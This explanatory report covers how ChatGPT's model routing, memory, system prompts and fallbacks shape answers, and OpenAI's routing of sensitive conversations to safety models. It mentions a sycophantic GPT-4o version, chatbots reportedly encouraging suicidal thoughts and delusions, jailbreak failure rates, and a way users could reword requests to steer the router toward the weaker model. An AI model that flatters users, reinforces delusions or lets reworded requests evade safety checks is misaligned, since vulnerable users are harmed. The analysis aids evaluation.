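# How model routing, memory and app features determine which chatbot behaviour a user receives

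## From a language model to the answer a user sees

A language model is a trained network that produces text from the text it receives. The chatbot products ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each combine one or more language models with software that can choose which model answers, add instructions and stored facts about the user to the model's input, search the web, and format or filter the reply. Two people who type the same words into the same app can therefore get different answers, and both answers can differ from what the model returns to a programmer who calls it directly.

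The public uses chatbot products, but companies mostly describe the models behind them, and researchers mostly test those models. Some developers publish a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which states how their models should behave. Researchers usually examine behaviour through the API, the programming interface that lets a developer send text to a named model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users above 900 million, and those people use the model through the product.

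### One question, four people

Suppose that in late October 2026 four people ask, "I get a headache most afternoons. Should I give up coffee?" The first has a free ChatGPT account, and the second subscribes to ChatGPT Plus. The third also subscribes to Plus, and her account has two years of memory, which is information from earlier conversations that the software supplies to the model in later ones. It includes her night shifts and her blood-pressure tablets. The fourth is a researcher who sends the question through the API.

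Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to the apps and APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They divide the route from question to answer into nine layers. The last column of the table below separates what outsiders can see or set from what they can only guess.

| Layer | In the app | Through the API | An outsider can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A text box, which may process what the user enters | The exact text the developer sends | Set it |
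| Account and routing | Plan, test group, features switched on | A key and a model name | Choose the plan; guess at test groups |
| User context | Custom instructions, memory, earlier messages | Only what the developer includes | Set it on their own account |
| Provider instructions | A hidden system prompt | None by default | Guess, from copies in circulation |
| Inference settings | The provider's defaults | Adjustable on some models | Set some in the API; mostly guess in the app |
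| Serving hardware | Scheduling, batching, caching | Similar, perhaps under other policies | Guess |
| Model weights | The model behind the name on screen | The closest documented name | See the name; guess at the exact version |
| Tools | May start automatically | None unless the developer asks | Switch some off |
| Output processing | Formatting, citations, possibly filters | A raw response | See the result; guess at filters |

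All four questions begin as the same line of text, but an app's interface can change how a prompt is submitted. One company's interface turned pasted prompts of several paragraphs into file attachments, so Wang, Baumann and colleagues avoided pasting any prompts.

The user's plan then affects which model answers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, Free and Go accounts get GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats, Plus and the larger plans get GPT-6 Sol, and a reasoning option called Pro uses another model, GPT-6 Astra. API prices give a rough idea of the gap between Luna and Sol. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, Luna launched at a twentieth of Sol's price per token (tokens are the word fragments that models take in and produce). The model can also change within a plan. A Plus subscriber who moves from the Chat tab to Work, the part of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks, can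 get the newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

Within an account, a router may choose which model answers each message. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. A year later, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026), Plus and Pro accounts had one model for both quick answers and reasoning. A router may also switch models when a message shows signs of being sensitive or risky, which a question about headaches might or might not do. When a user reaches a usage limit, a fallback model takes over. In June 2026, OpenAI allowed Plus and Go users 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours before moving their chats to a mini version. Employers could also affect which model answered, because OpenAI gave workspace administrators a setting that sent reasoning requests from the app's Auto mode to a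 smaller thinking model.

The two subscribers' requests diverge at the user-context layer. Both use Sol, but the software adds material from one woman's past to her question, perhaps as a user profile that summarises facts about her, her interests and her views. Memory is tied to the account, so she would lose this context if she asked from a second account. The researcher's request contains only the context she put there herself.

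The provider then adds its own instructions, called the system prompt, which the model processes before the user's message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt with a request for healthy recipes. When a user asks what to cook, the model suggests a healthy recipe, though the user never mentioned health. Several parties can add such instructions, and OpenAI trains its models to rank system messages above developers' messages and developers' messages above users'. The three app users all get a system prompt. A plain API call has none, so a researcher who wants to imitate the app has to rely on circulating copies of its system prompt, which may be incomplete or out of date.

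Inference settings control how the model generates text. For example, temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and reasoning effort controls how much work the model does before it answers. ChatGPT lets users choose a reasoning level. The API usually exposes more settings, but GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, so researchers cannot vary it on that model even through the API. The layer below these settings is the serving hardware, which schedules requests and groups them into batches, and which nobody outside the company can inspect.

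The exact weights behind an answer are harder to identify than the model's name suggests. Companies do not generally reveal which checkpoint, or saved version of a model's weights, produced a given answer in the app. OpenAI offers an API name, chat-latest, that points to the newest ChatGPT model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. It lists gpt-6-sol separately, so the researcher has two plausible names for the subscriber's model. For the free user's model, she would have to use gpt-6-luna without knowing whether it matches.

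Tools may then run. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT had web browsing on by default when GPT-5 launched, while many API queries used no browsing. The app can also draw on connected health records, bank accounts and mailboxes. Developers can build similar tools but cannot reproduce these app-only ones exactly. Users cannot always switch tools off. Wang, Baumann and colleagues could do so in ChatGPT and Claude, but in Gemini they had to begin every prompt with "Please do not use web search" and trust the model to comply.

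Finally, the app formats the output. Since October, ChatGPT has been able to place diagrams and working calculators inside a reply, and the answer to the headache question might include a side-by-side comparison of likely causes. The free user gets an answer from Luna, while the subscribers get answers from Sol, whose input for one of them mentioned night shifts and tablets. The researcher gets raw text from the model she named, without a system prompt, memory or search unless she supplied them.

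### Why a test through the API counts as evidence about the app

Despite the layers between the model and the user, an API test is reasonable evidence about ChatGPT, because much of a model's behaviour comes from training, which changes the weights, and the model keeps those weights wherever it is used. In 2025, a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users more than the facts or good advice supported. OpenAI withdrew that version and adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service. In its account, OpenAI judged that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than further training. If that holds generally, a test of the model alone captures much of the behaviour users will see.

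In mid-2026, OpenAI's page *Chat Latest* described that API name as pointing to the Instant model then used in ChatGPT. This description almost encourages researchers to treat the API model and ChatGPT as the same thing.

Testing the app is also slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues started from six general-ability benchmarks containing 28,659 questions, and limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the services. A single pass would take almost 24 days at that pace. They used a selection of 858 questions instead. Terms of service are another obstacle. OpenAI's help page for Enterprise accounts counts automatic extraction of data as abusive usage.

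The same model name can refer to different versions in an app and an API. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a contributor explained that ChatGPT ran a version of GPT-4o updated that week, while the API's gpt-4o still pointed to a version from August 2024. Anyone who tested "GPT-4o" through the default API name was therefore testing an older version than the one ChatGPT users had. Even with closer matching between app and API, Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that API scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher than app scores.

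### The probability of a behaviour

One formula organizes the subject. Let *B* be a behaviour, such as telling the user to see a doctor, *u* a user and *x* a message. Then

$$P(B \mid u, x) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid u, x)\; P(B \mid m, x, c_u, t_u)$$

The chance that a user sees a given behaviour is a sum over every model *m* that might answer. Each term is the chance that the product uses that model for this user and message, multiplied by the chance that the model then shows the behaviour, given the user's context *c* and tools *t*. Context here covers everything the software places around the message, including the system prompt, and *m* is best read as a checkpoint together with its inference settings.

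In an invented example of how the parts interact, the Plus subscriber's question goes to Sol 90% of the time and to a model for sensitive topics 10% of the time. Sol recommends seeing a doctor in 40% of its answers and the other model in 90%, so the subscriber's chance of getting that advice is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 45%. The other subscriber has the same routing, but the mention of blood-pressure tablets raises Sol's rate to 70%, so her chance is 72%. The researcher, who tests Sol with no context, measures 40%, which is correct for the model but too low for both subscribers.

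The formula simplifies by treating each message as the work of one model, although GPT-6 Pro can now run several agents in parallel on parts of a task. It also describes a single moment, although OpenAI regularly updates the model behind chat-latest. It still separates three explanations that people tend to confuse when they argue about chatbots.

Free users and subscribers sometimes get different answers because different models produce them. In August 2026, free accounts had GPT-5.6 Luna, which Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) described as the smallest model of its family. The Decoder warned that smaller models are generally more error-prone.

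A change of context can redirect a model's behaviour without changing its parameters, according to *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey of memory methods. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared offline evaluation, which uses isolated API calls, with field evaluation, which uses people's logged-in accounts. They asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste prompts into their own accounts and sent the same prompts to the models through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the offline answers and 35% of the field answers. This drop does not isolate the effect of memory, because system prompts, search and perhaps checkpoints could also differ.

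The same model can give two different answers to the same input, because it normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' shopping advice, found that repeating a request could change the recommended product. Setting the temperature to zero should make the model pick the most likely token every time, but it does not remove all the variation. In Wang, Baumann and colleagues' API runs at that setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer across runs on 99% of the items in a test of social bias. Two screenshots showing different answers are therefore weak evidence that routing or memory caused the difference. A paired comparison, which sends the same prompts to the app and to the closest matching API model, needs several runs on each side to distinguish a real gap from random variation.

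By repeating a prompt, an outside researcher can account for randomness but can't determine whether the model or the input changed. In the API, she can hold the model name fixed and vary the context, but in the app she can only turn off the features that have a switch and infer the rest. Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared accounts on the same plan and found no statistically reliable differences in accuracy, but they could not rule out that some accounts were in undisclosed test groups.

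### Three senses of "hidden"

Critics often describe these layers as hidden, which can mean different things. Some facts are undisclosed, usually including which checkpoint produced a particular answer, which test group an account is in and, for many products, the full system prompt. Outsiders have only indirect evidence about these facts.

Other facts are public, but the app may not show them when they matter. A help page can state that chats move to a smaller model after 160 messages, but a user who has not read it will know about the switch only if the app marks it. The same is true when an administrator redirects employees to a smaller thinking model, since they have little reason to look this up. Some disclosures give only a general rule. In June 2026 OpenAI told free users that their GPT-5.5 limits might vary with market, system conditions and individual usage, but a user cannot work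 out their current limit from that.

Some of what the app displays openly also cannot be reproduced by anyone else. The app shows the sources under a shopping recommendation, but when *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* compared the websites shown in the app with those returned through the API, the average overlap was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Similarly, if two years of memory shaped a subscriber's answer, a researcher with the same question and model name cannot recreate it without her context. More documentation would help little with that problem, which is why Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to give researchers anonymized or synthetic user profiles that resemble the real ones.

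## Company records of automatic switching between fast and reasoning models

Outsiders rely mainly on OpenAI's system cards, release notes and help articles to learn which ChatGPT model is likely to answer a message. OpenAI introduced automatic switching across its plans in August 2025, then withdrew it from free accounts that December and from Plus and Pro accounts in September 2026. These documents give fairly precise dates, plans and model names, but very little information about how often the switching picked a suitable model.

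### The router behind the name GPT-5

The name GPT-5 covered several models. According to OpenAI's system card of 7 August 2025, a router chose between gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model that succeeded o3. The API had no router. A reasoning model produces a long internal chain of thought before it answers, which usually helps on hard questions. Each model had a mini version as its fallback.

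OpenAI said the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit intent. It gave an example only for intent, a user who writes "think hard about this". The router might treat the question about headaches and coffee as simple because it is short and conversational. If the user also asked for a comparison with six months of blood-pressure readings, the message would be more complex and might need a tool. These are guesses, because OpenAI's description gives no weights or thresholds.

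After launch, OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use: when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. A user who gets a quick answer and then picks the reasoning model for the same question gives evidence that the router chose badly. The signals can conflict, because people may prefer a fast or flattering answer to a correct one. Correctness is also hard to measure when a question has no agreed answer. OpenAI did not name compliance with the Model Spec as a signal, although it did not present the list as complete. Because training continued, tests in August and November might examine differently trained routers.

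### Separate scores for the fast and reasoning models

The system card mainly evaluates gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, and it scores them separately. On several tests the two were far apart.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks about violence | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| Sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.052 |
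| HealthBench Hard, a test on difficult health conversations | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Correct answers to short factual questions, without web search | 55% | 46% |

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On jailbreaks about non-violent crime, the fast model gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the reasoning model and 6.3% for GPT-4o, the fast model's predecessor. A user who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 therefore got safer answers on this measure only when the router used the reasoning model.

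OpenAI also had external testers run campaigns inside ChatGPT itself, and two outside groups spent two weeks attacking the app's connections to other services. They reported 47 findings, including 10 notable issues. This kind of testing finds faults but doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter them. OpenAI also measured gpt-5-main on real traffic in early trials, where sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. These measurements are much closer to what users received, but they cover only one model. The card's safety evaluations include no score for the mix of answers that the router delivered.

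OpenAI said it did not repeat the tests for gpt-5-thinking-pro because it judged the results for gpt-5-thinking to be strong proxies. Gpt-5-thinking-pro runs the same model with more computation in parallel. This argument is reasonable for two settings of one model, but it doesn't apply to a mixture of two models with different scores.

### Why two scores do not give a third

An invented example shows how much the missing score can matter. ChatGPT receives 100,000 messages, of which 10,000 are hard. The fast model breaks a certain rule on 20% of the hard messages, and the reasoning model breaks it on 5%. Both break it on 1% of the easy messages.

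| Arrangement | Violations on hard messages | Violations on easy messages | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model answers everything | 2,000 | 900 | 2.9% |
| Reasoning model answers everything | 500 | 900 | 1.4% |
| Router sends 7,000 hard messages to the reasoning model | 950 | 900 | 1.85% |
| Router sends a random 7,000 messages to the reasoning model | 1,895 | 900 | about 2.8% |

In the third row, the fast model answers the remaining 3,000 hard messages and breaks the rule on 600 of them, while the reasoning model breaks it on 350 of its 7,000. In the fourth row, a random 7% of traffic contains only about 700 hard messages, so the fast model still answers 9,300 of them. If *r* is the share of hard messages that reach the reasoning model, the overall rate is

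$$0.1\,[\,0.20(1-r) + 0.05\,r\,] + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.029 - 0.015\,r$$

Weighting the two models' scores by their share of messages gives the correct overall rate only if the router picks messages at random. If the fast model scores 2.9% and the reasoning model 1.4% on typical traffic, and the reasoning model handles 7% of messages, the weighted average is 0.93 × 2.9% + 0.07 × 1.4%, or 2.8%. But the real rate could be as low as 1.85% if every message sent to the reasoning model is hard, or as high as 2.9% if every one is easy. To calculate it, an analyst also needs *r*, which OpenAI's description of the router does not give.

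A single value of *r* may not be enough either. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can reword a hard request so that it looks easy. If the router then classifies the request as easy, it sends it to the model that is easier to jailbreak, which makes *r* lower for hostile messages than for honest ones.

### Thirteen months of automatic switching

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* presented GPT-5 as a simplification, with a "single auto-switching system" as the default for every logged-in user. Subscribers could still select GPT-5 Thinking themselves. Many users objected within hours, partly because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and other familiar models from the menu. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the switcher had not worked for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for subscribers and added a choice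 between Auto, Fast and Thinking.

GPT-5.1 followed in November 2025 and kept an Auto option in ChatGPT. The API had no equivalent, so researchers could test the fast model or the reasoning model there but could not reproduce how Auto chose between them.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go users, who then got the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. Wired reported that month that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning from under 1% to 7%, but had also reduced daily use of ChatGPT. The longer wait for reasoning models could explain the drop. Neither finding separates the router's effect from those of the other changes that came with GPT-5. The 7% is a share of users, not messages, and is unrelated to the 7% in the example above.

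Subscribers kept Auto for longer, but it became harder to find on 17 March 2026, when OpenAI reduced the model menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro. According to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's note, Auto moved into a Configure menu as "Auto-switch to Thinking" and stayed on for anyone whose last chat had used it. TechRadar found the setting on by default. A subscriber could therefore select Instant and receive an answer from Thinking.

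In August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers got a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol. 9to5Mac reported that it had a slider for the amount of thought. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had announced its plan to merge its fast and reasoning models. Any automatic switch from Instant to Thinking now changed how long the model reasoned, but not the model's name. The switch could still affect the model's behaviour, because the same weights can behave differently with more reasoning.

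That arrangement lasted about five weeks. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users worldwide on 14 September, though ChatGPT could still switch for safety. By mid-October, OpenAI's help article *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would no longer change the thinking level for these subscribers. The system card had used almost the same phrase to show how a user could influence the router.

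Some switching by difficulty remained. In December 2026, ChatGPT Business still had a setting that let Instant use additional thinking automatically. Since September, ChatGPT Voice has been able to use a larger model to search or work through harder questions.

### What happens after a usage limit

OpenAI used fallback models before it introduced the router. In May 2025, it made GPT-4.1 mini the fallback for free users who had used up their GPT-4o allowance. GPT-5 had its own mini versions. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 mini became the fallback for subscribers who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and in July GPT-5.5 Instant Mini took the same role for the fast model. OpenAI kept these last two models out of the menu, so subscribers could receive answers from them but could not select them to see how they behaved.

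The system card gives some idea of how falling back from gpt-5-thinking to gpt-5-thinking-mini could change answers. On short factual questions without web search, the mini model was right 22% of the time, against 55% for the full reasoning model. It gave fewer wrong answers, 26% against 40%, because it declined to answer more often. On HealthBench Hard, the mini model scored 40.3%, well above gpt-5-main, the full-size fast model. A subscriber moved to the mini model could therefore still get a better answer to a health question than someone whose message was normally routed to gpt-5-main.

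A heavy user may reach the usage limit and be switched to a fallback model every afternoon, perhaps in the middle of a long conversation, while someone who sends five messages a day may never be switched. A short test from a new account will miss this change.

OpenAI has recently removed some automatic fallbacks and kept others. Everyday text chats on Free and Go accounts have had no fixed limit since August 2026, apart from safeguards against abuse. In September, OpenAI stopped moving Plus and Pro users to a mini voice model when they reached a voice limit. The most expensive plans still have a fallback for their strongest chat model. On the $200 Pro plan, subscribers who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance are automatically switched to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its Medium level. That fallback may not last long, since unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) reported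 that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ChatGPT on 23 December.

### Differences between plans in December 2026

On 23 November 2026, OpenAI began adding GPT-6.2 to ordinary chats on its paid plans. The following description of the arrangement combines OpenAI's release notes with its help article as it stood on 4 December.

| Plan | Ordinary chats | How a user gets more reasoning | After a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
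| Free and Go | Luna, the smaller model | Selects Think | No fixed limit on everyday text |
| Plus | GPT-6.2 | Selects Medium or High | May continue on another model |
| Pro | GPT-6.2, with GPT-6 Pro as an option | Selects a level up to Extra High, or Pro | GPT-5.6 Thinking, after GPT-6 Pro on the $200 plan |
| Business | GPT-6.2, with GPT-6 Pro as an option | Selects a level, or leaves automatic thinking on | Depends on the plan's allowance |
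| Enterprise | Depends partly on the administrator | Depends partly on the administrator | Depends on workspace settings |

OpenAI's documentation gives two names for the free model, so a researcher who wants to match the free product through the API can't be certain which to use. The release notes record that Free and Go accounts moved to GPT-6 Luna in October, and Moon reported the same expansion in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (2026). The help article still named GPT-5.6 Luna in December, but it is probably out of date on this point, since it also states that GPT-5.6 Luna "is becoming" the default, a change OpenAI announced in August.

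OpenAI's tests suggest that a user's plan affects accuracy. In August, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol. Luna, the free model, therefore gave such answers roughly a fifth more often than Sol (about 38 versus 32 for every 100 from GPT-5.5 Instant).

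The November update may also have widened the gap in safety. According to unwire.hk, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 complied with its safety policies in 91% to 94% of challenging conversations, against 77% to 80% for GPT-6. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reported these figures as part of an improvement in safety for under-age users, so they may not apply to adults' conversations. They are also internal results and include no separate score for Luna. If they hold more generally, paying users got a noticeably safer model first. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reported that OpenAI had not announced when Free and Go users would receive it.

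OpenAI linked one of its safety assessments to the product more clearly than it had in 2025. The statement GeekWeek quoted names both the app and a dated version: "GPT-6.2 (November 23 version) in ChatGPT". However, unwire.hk pointed out that Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluation firm, had scored the API version of GPT-6.2 Sol at its maximum setting, not the version tuned for chats.

### The case for routing and the objections to it

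The main argument for a router is that most people don't choose a model from the menu. If Wired's figure is right, fewer than one free user in a hundred used a reasoning model before OpenAI's software began choosing for them. The others were probably getting worse answers to hard questions than the product could give, as the difference of more than 20 points on HealthBench Hard suggests. Someone asking about a symptom has little reason to know that a menu setting affects the advice. A router can also reduce waiting by sending simple questions to the faster model.

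The record doesn't settle whether routers exist to save money. Reasoning uses more computing, and the company decides when to use it. At launch, the router gave free users more reasoning, which must have raised the cost of serving them. The December change presumably lowered that cost, but OpenAI may have made it to save money, to reverse the reported loss of daily use, or both. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking and cited users' preference for faster responses. Faster responses are also cheaper, so saving money can't be ruled out as a motive.

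Users who objected to losing control had a stronger case, because in August 2025 OpenAI removed models that people had chosen deliberately, then restored some of them under pressure. But since September 2026, a Plus subscriber who never touches the slider stays on its current setting however hard the question is, unless ChatGPT switches for safety. People who do not know what the slider does may therefore be worse off than when the router chose for them, even though the router made mistakes.

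Users also could not always tell which model had answered, a problem OpenAI could have reduced without giving up routing. In June 2026, according to OpenAI, users who selected Thinking manually always saw a trace of the reasoning, but a message that Instant had passed to Thinking might show none if the reasoning was brief. A missing trace therefore did not prove that Instant had answered. OpenAI had stated in October 2025 that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but this helps only people who already suspect a switch. The August 2026 update was meant to keep the model's tone the same as users moved to higher effort. A consistent tone makes the conversation smoother but also removes a clue that something has changed.

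### Gaps in the company record

OpenAI's release notes describe the changes it intended, which can differ from what users receive. When the company shortened thinking times on 10 January 2026, it also reduced the Extended setting by mistake. Until it corrected the error on 4 February, subscribers who chose Extended got less reasoning than before, under the same model name and setting label. OpenAI explained this in an entry dated 4 February, so a researcher who relied on the notes in January would have missed the reduction.

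A dated entry also does not show what a particular account had that day. OpenAI introduces most changes gradually, and some depend on workspace settings. When OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to the Work tab in October 2026, it noted that "some Plus and Pro users" might see Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol among the default presets. Two people on the same plan could therefore start from different models, and OpenAI did not explain in the note how it chose which users saw which model.

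Help articles are even harder to use as a record, because OpenAI revises them in place. In mid-October, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that Instant no longer switched for complex requests on Plus and Pro, and that ChatGPT could still switch for safety. By 21 November, OpenAI had removed both statements. A subscriber reading in December could not tell from the article whether OpenAI had changed the switching or only shortened the page.

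## Moving sensitive conversations to a different model

OpenAI began testing safety routing in September 2025 and still mentioned it in its help article in mid-October 2026. An easy question can trigger it as readily as a hard one. The people asking about headaches and coffee would probably never encounter it, unless one of them added that the pain had left her feeling hopeless.

### OpenAI's plan of 2 September 2025

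OpenAI announced the plan while facing criticism over several deaths. The parents of a 16-year-old in California had sued the company after his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In another case, a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT appeared to support his paranoid delusions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*.

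OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send "some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. It gave the example of a conversation in which its system detected signs of acute distress.

OpenAI moved sensitive conversations to its reasoning models mainly because of how it trains them. Its method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about safety guidelines before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed the guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. OpenAI also had a reason to move people off GPT-4o in particular, as its *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

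OpenAI gave no exact start date and no threshold for acute distress. It also did not explain what users would see when a switch happened.

### Users notice a model called gpt-5-chat-safety

Over the last weekend of September, some people using GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering them. A user reported this on X on 27 September, and others identified the replacement as gpt-5-chat-safety, a name that did not appear in OpenAI's announcement. According to dev.ua, which cited Bleeping Computer, GPT-4o chats moved to this model when they touched on emotional or sensitive topics.

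Since August, users of the app had been able to see which model produced an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button, The Decoder reported. But one user complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), that the mobile app gave no sign of a switch and that the desktop version had only a tiny information icon. A paying subscriber in another thread, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, had learned of the "safety routing" test from customer support and wanted a way to opt out.

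Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to handle them with extra care. The system made this decision separately for each message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Turley added that the goal was always to give answers aligned with the Model Spec.

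One conversation could therefore contain replies from two models. A GPT-4o user might mention a bereavement, get a reply from GPT-5, then return to GPT-4o with the next message. To a user who did not know about the switch, GPT-4o would seem to have briefly changed character.

### The announced trigger and the reported one

The descriptions of the system differ on both what triggers a switch and which model takes over.

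| Source | Trigger | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 September | Some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress | A reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking |
| Turley, 28 September | Sensitive and emotional topics | A reasoning model, or a GPT-5 model designed for these topics |
| Users' findings, late September | Affection, praise, questions about the chatbot's persona | gpt-5-chat-safety |
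| Users' findings, late September | Requests that might involve something illegal | gpt-5-a-t-mini |
| OpenAI, 3 October | Sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress | GPT-5 Instant, if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model |

The Decoder pointed out that Turley's wording was broader than the plan's. The two are technically compatible, because OpenAI had mentioned acute distress only as an example, but few readers of the September plan would have expected it to apply to a compliment.

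The evidence about compliments comes mainly from *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), an independent write-up of 48 exchanges by one tester. Lex used metadata that ChatGPT attached to the replies. For the switched messages, the metadata showed that an "autoswitcher" was on and had determined the outcome, and that the model that answered was gpt-5-chat-safety.

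This metadata is good evidence that the product switched models on those messages, since it came from OpenAI's own software. It is better evidence than a user's impression that the tone had changed, but it does not show why the switch happened or what the label stood for. The label could have referred to a separately trained model or to an existing one with a different system prompt.

Lex inferred the reasons from the prompts, with help from another language model, DeepSeek V3.1. In the most striking pair, the tester asked for a shorter version of the last reply, and the selected model answered. The tester then made much the same request after the words "That's amazing, Nexus", their name for the chatbot, and gpt-5-chat-safety answered. Lex called this a direct A/B test and concluded that the router reacted to personal framing. That is a reasonable guess, but the pair does not prove it, because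 OpenAI's router considered the context of the conversation and Lex did not show that the earlier messages were the same in both cases. The tester also ran each request only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that Lex isolated the exchanges that had triggered a switch and discussed the notable ones. To learn how often harmless affection triggers a switch, a researcher would also have to count the affectionate messages that didn't trigger one, across many users. Examples from one tester with one named persona can show that false alarms happened, if these were false alarms, but not how common they were.

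Lex also tested GPT-5 in Auto mode, where users had already let the software choose a model, but most of the anger came from people who had selected GPT-4o. The evidence for their complaint comes from other users' reports and from OpenAI's confirmation, because Turley opened his statement by acknowledging the strong reactions to "4o responses".

Some complaints may have a cause other than the routing of sensitive messages. In the forum thread *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, one user reported getting GPT-5 thinking mini whichever model they selected. A system that switches models temporarily for sensitive messages should not do this, so a usage limit or a fault seems more likely.

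OpenAI therefore confirmed the central claim that ChatGPT could override a user's choice of model because of a message's topic. In the statement, Turley did not mention gpt-5-chat-safety, explain how the detector worked or say how many messages it switched. Lex's title calls the router "previously undisclosed", which is only partly accurate. OpenAI had announced the plan almost four weeks earlier, but users had to find out for themselves that the test had begun and how widely it applied.

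### The October update

On 3 October, five days after Turley's statement, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and began sending it sensitive conversations that had started in Auto or on a non-reasoning model. According to the release notes, Instant now handled sensitive questions as well as GPT-5 Thinking and could answer faster. OpenAI had originally planned to use reasoning models for these conversations, citing those models' advantages, but it dropped that part of the plan within about a month.

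OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the updated model with the 15 August version. Each score is the share of answers in which another language model found nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow.

| Category | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
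| Sexual, exploitative | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Illicit, non-violent | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Harassment, threatening | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Sexual, minors | 90.6% | 95.9% |
| Hate, non-violent | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Illicit, violent | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Personal data | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Hate, threatening | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

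The two largest gains are in the two new categories. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older model's score. OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the 27.3% does not mean that ChatGPT failed almost three-quarters of people with delusions. In its later addendum for GPT-5.1, OpenAI described its offline tests as typically very long conversations seeded with bad answers from earlier models. Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that OpenAI revealed very little about what the categories test beyond their names.

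The update also improved resistance to jailbreaks by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points in four categories. Accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

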